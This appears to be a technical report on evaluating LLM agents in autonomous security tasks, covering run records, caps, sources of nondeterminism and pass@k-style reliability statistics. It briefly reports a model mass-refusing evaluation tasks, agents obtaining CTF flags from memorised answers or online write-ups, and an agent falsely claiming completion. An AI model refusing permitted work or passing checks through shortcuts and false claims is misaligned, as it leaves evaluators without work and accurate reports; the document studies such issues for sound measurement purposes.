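# Cost, time and repeatability of LLM agent runs in autonomous security tasks

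## What an agent run is and what to record about it

An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results until it stops or is stopped. In an autonomous security task, the agent works on a computer system prepared as a target, without human guidance between steps. AI developers, government institutes and university groups run such agents to learn how capable the models are. Security firms run them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

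An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, at quite different cost and speed. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way to evaluate agents that do penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its flaws), and warn that a single run is rarely representative of expected performance. Measuring an agent's cost, speed or reliability therefore requires repeated runs, and a definition of what counts as one run.

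### The loop and how it ends

The loop in UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is about as simple as these get. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.) It goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a description of its role and the text of the task.
2. The model produces an output: sometimes hidden reasoning, often some commentary, and normally a tool call, for example a shell command.
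3. The harness executes the command inside an isolated Linux machine and captures the result.
4. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the new result but not the earlier hidden reasoning, and the model produces its next output.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stop condition applies.

If an output contains no tool call, the harness inserts a message telling the model to proceed. The agent in these tests had a Python tool, a shell, two tools for taking compiled programs apart, and one for submitting an answer. A run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, when the conversation exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of outputs and results. Most trajectories in these tests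 were 100 to 800 messages long.

The word "harness" has more than one meaning. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent harness a scaffold, and acknowledges that the boundaries are unclear in practice because benchmarks often include their own scaffolding. This report uses "harness" for both. A result applies to the model and harness together, and the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

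Kirgis and colleagues list four ordinary ways a run can end: the agent judges that it has finished, or it reaches a step limit, a timeout or a cost cap. A practical record also needs to cover breakdowns, such as an outage at the model's provider, which end a run for reasons unrelated to the task.

A cap is any limit on tokens, steps, time or money at which the harness stops the run. Evaluators set caps because agents get stuck and a single command can hang indefinitely. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source harness, still scores a run that reaches a cap, nearly always as "incorrect", according to *Setting Limits*, part of its manual. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the score depend partly on the cap. In UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When the testers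 removed the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. A reader who saw only the capped figures might have attributed the shortfall to a lack of skill. Statisticians call a run censored when a cap or an outage cuts it short, since nobody knows how it would have ended.

The success check, or verifier, has to use evidence other than the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that their flight is booked, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

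### From single runs to a benchmark score

A task is a fixed problem with a fixed success criterion. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start. Several runs of the same task under the same settings form a set of repeated runs, and a benchmark score combines many such sets into one number. In UK AISI's transcript study, nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs, and the headline results were nine percentages.

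The rule for combining several runs into one score is easy to overlook. In Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made benchmarks for Inspect, the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* counts a task as solved if any of its ten runs finds the answer. An evaluator who changes the number of runs without naming a rule gets the average instead. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* describes Google DeepMind's security tasks, which also require one success in ten runs and have a default limit of 50 messages per run. An agent that succeeds exactly once in ten runs on every task scores 100% under the any-of-ten rule and 10% under the average. Researchers call the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds pass@k, the probability that a single run succeeds pass@1, and the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k.

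### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise with a hidden string, the flag, that a player can normally find only by solving the problem. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses about a hundred CTF tasks from picoCTF, ranging in difficulty from basic file searching to reverse engineering and network exploits. The agent can only execute shell commands and submit a flag. The software compares each submission with the true flag, and after a wrong guess the agent may try again or give up.

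A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack needs many linked steps. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across four subnets and roughly 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The difference in scale between ranges and narrow tasks affects how many runs an evaluator can afford. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model got five attempts at each narrow task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs at the range, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A full 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten cost about $850 for one model on one range. Ranges give more information per run, because the evaluator can count the steps an agent completed before it stalled. The field is also moving towards ranges. *Dynamic Cyber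 Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that CTF benchmarks are approaching saturation, but that static ranges are getting easier for agents too.

Both kinds of task suit repetition because software can often check success and the evaluator can restore the target between runs. With automatic checking, the hundredth run needs no more expert attention than the first. By contrast, Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research report written by an agent is any good. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs each challenge on a full virtual machine and resets or reloads it before the next attempt, to keep the runs independent. Without a reset, a second run could inherit files or altered accounts from the first. Conde and colleagues point out that penetration testing can modify the target, which is a problem on systems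 that can't simply be restored.

Automatic checking can confirm that an agent submitted the right flag, but not how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges to separate real exploitation from memorised flags and lookups, and Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found CTF answers in online blogs. This matters for measuring repeatability, because a flag memorised in training would probably turn up in run after run and make the agent look highly reliable.

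### What each run's record needs

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Identity | A unique label that ties the run to its task, trajectory and score |
| Outcome | The result of the success check, separate from the agent's own claim |
| Reason for stopping | Success, agent declared itself finished, which cap, outage or crash |
| Tokens by type | Input, output (with reasoning), and text that the provider stored or reused from its cache |
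| Money | The amount, the price list behind it, and whether it is a calculation or a bill |
| Elapsed time | Start to end, with waiting time noted separately |
| Model version | The name the harness requested and the name the provider returned |
| Settings | Prompts, tools, caps, sampling and reasoning settings, and any change during the run |
| Harness version | The exact release, including the grading code |
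| State of the target | The version of the target and confirmation of the reset |

Without adequate records, differences between sets of results can be impossible to explain. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Susnjak and Halgamuge, 2026) compares two general-purpose agents, but the problem also applies to security agents. The study had two sets of results for the same 23 prompts, and the outcomes disagreed on 8 prompts for one agent and 10 for the other. The records do not establish whether the agents ran again, the environment changed or someone rescored the old runs, so the paper does not treat the disagreements as evidence about reliability. The more detailed dataset records a cause for only 7 of its 30 failures.

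The record of a run should include why it stopped, as well as whether it passed. In UK AISI's transcript study, about 30% of one model's trajectories were some 800 messages long and consisted almost entirely of refusals. The model called the answer-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, largely to decline the task. Pass-or-fail scoring counts those runs as ordinary failures, but the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had never attempted.

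Logged costs can be wrong without anyone noticing. Inspect calculates cost from the counts of each token type and a price list. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, the logged cost was exactly double the true one in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The software had added up usage at two layers that carried the same response. The error varied from run to run, so halving all the totals would not have corrected them. *AgentEval* (2026) describes its older token counts and execution times as recorded resource units, not as an invoice, which seems the right practice.

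The record should also include the grading code, for similar reasons. On the same leaderboard, one harness had an accuracy of 0.30 because the grading code graded only runs that ended in certain ways and stored the rest as failures. Correct grading raised the accuracy to 0.43, with no change to the agent.

The record of a run needs to identify the model more precisely than by its product name. In UK AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, where no model had completed it before. The system behind *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the model name it requests and the one the provider reports, since a requested name may not point to a stable model. The older records in *AgentEval* kept only the requested alias, so it is hard to establish afterwards which model ran.

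Interruptions should be recorded separately. When an evaluator retries an interrupted evaluation in Inspect, the harness reuses the finished runs and writes a new log file beside the old one, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. An analyst who adds up costs from only the new file is likely to miss money spent on the interrupted runs. *Log Files* also uses the status "success" for any evaluation that ran to completion, whether or not the agent solved anything. Inspect can also log changes made to settings midway through an evaluation, including who made them, when and why, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. Without such an entry, a reader of the log could not tell, for example, that someone had raised the time limit after the sixth run.

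### An invented example: ten runs of one task

The following figures are invented. An evaluator runs one agent ten times on one CTF task, resets the target each time, and caps every run at $10 and 120 minutes. To keep the arithmetic simple, any run that reaches one limit reaches the other at the same time.

| Run | How it ended | Success check | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct flag | Pass | $2 | 20 min |
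| 2 | Correct flag | Pass | $3 | 35 min |
| 3 | Correct flag | Pass | $4 | 40 min |
| 4 | Correct flag | Pass | $7 | 90 min |
| 5 to 8 | Stopped at the cap | Fail | $10 each | 120 min each |
| 9 | Agent wrongly declared itself finished | Fail | $1 | 10 min |
| 10 | Provider outage | Unknown | $1 | 5 min |
| All ten | | 4 passes | $58 | 680 min |

Someone could truthfully report that this agent succeeds in 40% of runs, that a successful run costs $4 on average, and that the agent can solve the task in 20 minutes.

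The 40% is four passes out of ten runs, with the outage in run 10 counted as a failure of the agent. Without run 10, the rate is four out of nine, or 44%. The 40% also doesn't show that four runs were still going when the harness stopped them, and some of those might have succeeded under a higher cap. A harness that accepted the agent's own claim of success would have counted run 9 as a pass and reported 50%. Under the any-of-ten rule, the task counts as solved.

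The $4 is the average cost of the four successful runs, runs 1 to 4, which cost $16 in total. But an evaluator can't pay only for the runs that will succeed. This one spent $58 to get four successes, so the cost per success was $14.50.

The 20 minutes is the time of the fastest successful run. The other three successes took 35, 40 and 90 minutes, and only one run in ten had produced the flag within 20 minutes. The $4 figure comes from a different run, which took 40 minutes. The 20-minute run cost $2.

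## Why identical runs end differently

The ten runs in the invented example shared a prompt, a set of tools and a freshly reset target, but ended in four different ways. Real agents vary like this too, and the causes range from the model's choice of its next word to the software that controls when the run stops. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort these causes into layers and note which ones an evaluator can control. For example, a fixed random seed makes a model's random choices repeatable, but it doesn't stop a web page from changing or a server from timing out.

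### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software called the decoder converts the scores into probabilities and normally picks a token at random according to them. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token added to the text. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the decoder favours high-scoring tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking token i is:

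p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token's probability falls from 87% at temperature 0.5 to 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2.

Agents write so many tokens that even slight randomness will make two runs diverge. If the decoder had a 99% chance of picking the top token at each step, two runs would have about a one-in-seven chance of matching for their first 100 tokens and practically no chance of matching for 1,000.

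### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Setting T to 0 in the formula would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead always picks the highest-scoring token at temperature 0. This removes the random draw, but runs can still differ because the scores vary slightly.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that a language model's outputs vary mainly because the workload changes, which can change the order of additions. For a given workload, the routines that run the model usually add numbers in a fixed order (summarized in Willison, 2025). The popular explanation was that graphics chips (GPUs) do many additions in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order,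 but the paper argues that this is not the main cause.

A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with demand. GPU routines split long sums differently for different batch sizes, according to *LLM-42* (2026), so they add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. This usually has no visible effect, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can put "butter" first, and everything after that word may change. A security agent's output can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same server.

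Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes an experiment in which 1,000 outputs agreed for 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 the other. Rounding differences between chips, drivers and software libraries add to the problem. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

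Engineers can fix the batching problem by writing routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a fix for SGLang, a free program for running models. In 50 trials with varied batches, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. The fix slowed the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. Evaluators who host a model can accept the slowdown, but those who pay for access to a commercial model usually don't have the option. The problem was still current in November 2026, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examined extra training as another remedy.

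Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, measured how much results still vary at temperature 0, with seeds where the provider supported them. An agent system attempted 100 database tasks three times with each of three models. The number of tasks solved was fairly steady across attempts. It was 68, 70 and 70 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, and 56, 51 and 50 with GPT-4o. But the outcome changed between attempts on 7 individual tasks with Sonnet 4.5, 21 with GPT-4o and 22 with DeepSeek-3.2. These counts are probably too low, because a task that the agent solves 90% of the time would still pass all three attempts 73% of the time.

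### The provider, the machine and the harness

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and Joshi and colleagues note that the company returns a "system fingerprint" to help customers spot changes on its side. Bugs can also change a model's output. InfoQ reports that three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. An evaluator who ran half of a test in July and half in August could have mistaken the drop in quality for a property of the agent. Outages are easier to notice. One interrupted a study of 400 runs against a single test server, described later in this report.

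The machine an agent runs on affects its results more than many evaluators assume. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve at a command line. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic had treated these figures as strict limits, so its system killed any task that exceeded them, even for an instant. The company then ran the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels, from the strict limits to no limits.

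Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limits. The success rate didn't measurably improve between the strict limits and three times the recommended resources (p = 0.40), because most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended resources and no limits, it rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. With no limits, the success rate was 6 points higher than under the strict limits (p < 0.01).

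A little headroom removes random crashes, and a lot of headroom also makes the tasks easier. On one statistics task, some models began by installing many data-science packages, which used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and did not run out. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only coding benchmarks, but memory limits probably affect security agents similarly, since they also install tools and run heavy programs.

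Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method of first running tasks with generous limits, then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

Timing is harder to control. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure this formally. A network scan might finish in one run and time out in the next, leaving the agent with different information. Cached files from an earlier run can speed up a later one. Tasks can also change over months. Buchanan, Linderman and Re warn in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes.

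The harness's limits on steps and retries can turn a small difference between runs into opposite results. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. The agent ran six scenarios five times each, and 25 of the 30 runs agreed with the most common result for their scenario. The disagreements came mainly from runs that used up their retries or reached the step limit. When a run reached a verdict, the verdict was consistent. Limits on security agents probably have the same effect, since a run that needs 51 steps fails under a 50-step limit while one that needs 49 succeeds.

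### How a small difference grows

A different word in an agent's output can mean a different command, whose result feeds into the next step, while in a chatbot's answer it is often harmless. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, each token affects the next, and in the outer loop, each command changes what the agent sees and possibly the target itself.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) carried out the largest study of this process covered here, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in open-source software and automated tests check the repair. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. In each harness, it ran at its recommended temperature (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and at temperature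 0. They ran each of the twelve configurations on all 500 tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

The table gives the average score over the ten rounds, with the standard deviation between rounds in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
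| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A single round of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 could have scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Many papers claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from one round, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that such gains may be noise. They calculate that detecting a real 2-point gain takes about nine rounds per agent.

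The spread in scores was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six pairs, and it was larger in four. Ten rounds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but good evidence that it doesn't make them stable.

This is partly because two runs of the same task usually split within the first few percent of their tokens, with the median split in the first 1%. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 moved the median split from token 5 to token 56. With Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32. A delay of a few dozen tokens makes little difference when a run has many steps left.

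In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a web framework. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and succeeded. This is only one pair, which Bjarnason and colleagues presumably chose because it was striking, but it shows that a trivial change of wording can come before opposite results.

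Most early splits probably don't matter this much. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 trajectories from six models on 19 tasks, and found that agents generally used the same tools in the same order but gave them different arguments (the details a tool receives, such as a file name). Only the choice and order of tools predicted success. This is less reassuring for security work, because a security agent may do nearly everything through one shell tool, where the argument is the entire command. Both Django runs called the same tool with different arguments.

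Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated success rates for five attempts at each task. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature, a single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time (pass@1), at least one of five would succeed on 52.9% of tasks (pass@5), and all five would succeed on 15.5% (pass^5). Five attempts would therefore include both a success and a failure on about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figure was about 27%. The largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points, came at temperature 0, with Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym.

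These were coding tasks, not security tasks, and the models were well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026. The mechanism should also apply to security agents, which run in the same kind of loop, but the size of the spread may differ. Stronger models may vary less, but security benchmarks tend to be smaller, which makes their scores vary more. If individual tasks were equally unpredictable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 4 points on the 71 tasks in UK AISI's transcript study.

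### What an evaluator can fix

The table uses Hydari and Iqbal's layers, slightly rearranged.

| Layer | Possible controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Seed, temperature 0 | Rounding differences |
| Model's calculations | Deterministic mode, for a model the evaluator hosts | Most of the variation, for a commercial model |
| Provider | Exact model version | Outages, faults and unannounced changes |
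| Agent's machine | Fixed resources with some headroom | Brief overloads |
| Target and network | Resets, recorded responses, simulated time | Variation in any live service |
| Harness | Fixed version, caps and retry rules | Runs that finish close to a cap |

Recorded responses work in agent tests only while the agent keeps sending the same commands, because a new command has no recording to play back.

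*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these controls. Its 33 tasks test whether agents can use items such as temporary links and login tokens before they expire and without altering them. Such tasks would normally be very sensitive to delays, so the benchmark runs on a virtual clock controlled by the simulation, and a slow server doesn't make a link expire early. A seed fixes every random element of a task, such as the order of resources. The tests used temperature 0 and exact model versions. The software also stores a hash of each trajectory, a short code that changes if any part of the trajectory changes.

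Wang and colleagues found that 86.6% of the 733 model-task combinations they examined gave the same result in every run. Most of the rest involved eight tasks where timing was important. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the agents' strategies under time pressure and rule out scoring errors.

The result is good, but the controls may explain less of it than the figure suggests. Some of the models failed almost everything, so their results would have been largely consistent even without the controls. Wang and colleagues did not run a comparison with the controls switched off. Many of the models ran on providers' servers, so batching could still have caused some of the differences that they attribute to strategy. Each run was also limited to 600 seconds of real time, which a slow provider could use up regardless of the virtual clock.

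### Whether to suppress variation or measure it

Thinking Machines treats varying outputs as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues argue instead that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and that forcing it to give a single one hides the rest. In their experiments, testing each prompt once in deterministic mode made models look both less capable and less fragile than repeated sampling did, and rare harmful outputs appeared only with repeated sampling. They favor distributional reproducibility, where the mix of outcomes stays the same even though individual outputs differ.

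SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0, with a separate seed for each request. An evaluator could run an agent with ten seeds, get ten different trajectories, and replay any of them as long as the target behaved the same way. Replaying a run is very useful for finding out why it failed, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. But replaying one seed ten times would not measure how often the agent succeeds, because the agent would pass every time or fail every time, and a rounding error near the start might determine which.

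For security tests, it seems best to remove variation that comes from the test setup, such as leftover files and needless memory crashes, and keep variation that would be there in real use, such as the agent's random sampling. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other when random sampling was switched off by setting the temperature to 0. An attacker would have no reason to choose the weaker setting, so a test at temperature 0 could understate the risk.

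Whether to simulate network delays or use real ones depends on the purpose of the test. A laboratory comparing two models has good reason to simulate the delays, so that both face the same conditions. A firm that wants to know how an agent will perform on its own systems needs the real delays, and Wang and colleagues themselves advise checking agents under real-time conditions before using them.

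Pass rates miss some of the variation between runs, because two runs can succeed by different routes. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that compares two runs from the same starting point and adds up how far they contradict each other over later turns. They also trained a model to predict this measure, so an evaluator could get a consistency score at each turn without waiting for the run to finish.

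## Measuring stability across repeated runs

The best way to summarise ten pass-or-fail results from an agent on one task depends on how people will use the agent. The plain success rate suits someone who will run it once. Someone who can keep retrying wants to know whether at least one attempt will succeed, and someone who leaves the agent unattended every night needs every attempt to succeed.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

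The matching measures are pass@1, pass@k and pass^k, in that order. If a task has a fixed success probability p and the runs are independent, then:

- pass@1 = p
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate these numbers from n runs, of which c succeeded. The standard estimates are:

- pass@1 ≈ c / n
- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

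C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The second formula gives the chance that k runs picked at random from the n on record include at least one success. The third gives the chance that all k are successes.

In the invented example from the first section, four of ten runs succeeded, if the outage counts as a failure. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, 20 contain only failures and 4 contain only successes. So pass@1 is 40%, pass@3 is 1 − 20/120 = 83%, and pass^3 is 4/120 = 3%. If the outage run is excluded, the figures are 44%, 88% and 5%.

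*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that substituting c/n for p in the first set of formulas overstates pass^k on average. The substitution amounts to picking runs with replacement, so one successful run can count several times. Here it gives 78% for pass@3 and 6% for pass^3.

The standard estimates vary widely when k is close to n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to pick eight runs contains no failure, so the standard estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, while the shortcut gives 0.8^8 = 16.8%. One more success would have raised the standard estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the standard estimates average the correct 16.8%, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points with 10 runs, compared with about 7 points with 100. The shortcut's estimates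 from 10 runs vary almost as much and average 29%, which is too high.

Averaging over many tasks also helps, because errors in the standard estimates tend to cancel out. The pass^8 for a whole benchmark can therefore be usable even when the pass^8 for each task is not. The shortcut's errors don't cancel, because they are in the same direction on every task.

Both measures came from outside security. Milletarì and Kundu credit the pass@k estimator to a 2021 OpenAI paper on code generation, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench's best-known result: GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but solved only 25% of the tasks in all eight runs. The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but it is pass^8. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the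 agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Because success rates can vary this much between tasks, an evaluator should calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them, rather than apply the formulas to the overall success rate.

### What an average hides

Two agents with the same pass@1 can behave in opposite ways:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
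|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 40% of the time | 40% | 78% | 6% |
| Always solves 40% of the tasks, never the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Retrying helps the first agent a lot but doesn't help the second. The first agent can't be relied on for any particular task, while the second always solves tasks it has solved before.

A simple way to show the difference is to report how many tasks the agent always, sometimes and never solved. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%, so over ten runs per task it always solved about 36% of the tasks, sometimes solved about 42% and never solved about 22%.

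The split can also show whether a better model solves more cases or solves them more reliably. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents look for the cause of 90 software failures, three times each. When they replaced GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol in two multi-step harnesses, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved sometimes but not always fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so most of the gain was in reliability. Single rounds also became more informative. With Luna, three rounds in one harness scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while with Sol they all scored between 86.7% and 87.8%.

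Milletarì and Kundu found something similar when they compared a Qwen model's performance on about 500 business tasks before and after extra training. The training raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. With five attempts per task, the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

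The three shares depend on the number of runs, so they are comparable only when that number is the same. Extra runs can move a task from "always" or "never" to "sometimes", but cannot move it back.

Totals can also hide changes between two versions of an agent. A new version has a net gain of 20 always-solved tasks whether it gains 30 and loses 10 or gains 120 and loses 100. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use McNemar's test to distinguish these cases. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of tasks gained and c the number lost, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The first case gives 10 and the second 1.8. They also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and can therefore detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

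Both tests were applied to agents running at temperature 0 on software that is immune to batching effects. The number of tasks solved in every run fell by 20 for one small model and rose by about 20 for each of two others. None of the three models became fully repeatable. OpenCUA, for example, solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three runs.

### Consistency of outcomes, paths and resources

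pass^k mixes how capable an agent is with how repeatable it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two, with measures that run from 0 to 1.

**Outcome consistency** is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The invented example, with a success rate of 40%, scores 0.04. (An early preprint misstated this calculation, so older scores may not match.)

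**Trajectory consistency** has two versions. One compares how often each type of action appears in two runs, and the other compares the order of the actions. Suppose one run lists the files, reads one, runs a test and submits, while another takes the same actions but reads the file before listing. The first version gives a score of 1 because the frequencies are identical. The second gives 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits across four actions.

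**Resource consistency** is based on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The measure averages this coefficient over resources such as money, time and number of calls, then calculates exp(−average). The invented example scores about 0.5 for cost and time together. This score overstates consistency, because four runs have identical costs and times only as a result of the harness stopping them at the cap.

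Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature set to 0 where possible. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Token and compute use varied a lot, especially on the general-assistant tasks.

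Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Low success rates may also explain part of the result, since an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 4.9% of the longer tasks, so its outcomes could not vary much between runs. Outcome consistency is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

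The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average, not 0, because small samples rarely split evenly between successes and failures. If a security agent does everything through one shell tool, all its trajectories would look almost identical, so an evaluator would first have to sort the commands into types, such as reading files, scanning and running code.

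### How uncertain a success rate is

Four successes in ten runs is weak evidence of a 40% success rate. The Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty when the number of runs is small. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For four successes in ten runs, the interval for the success rate is 17–69%. This is compatible with a pass@3 from 42% to 97% and a pass^3 from 0.5% to 32%. With 40 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 31–50%.

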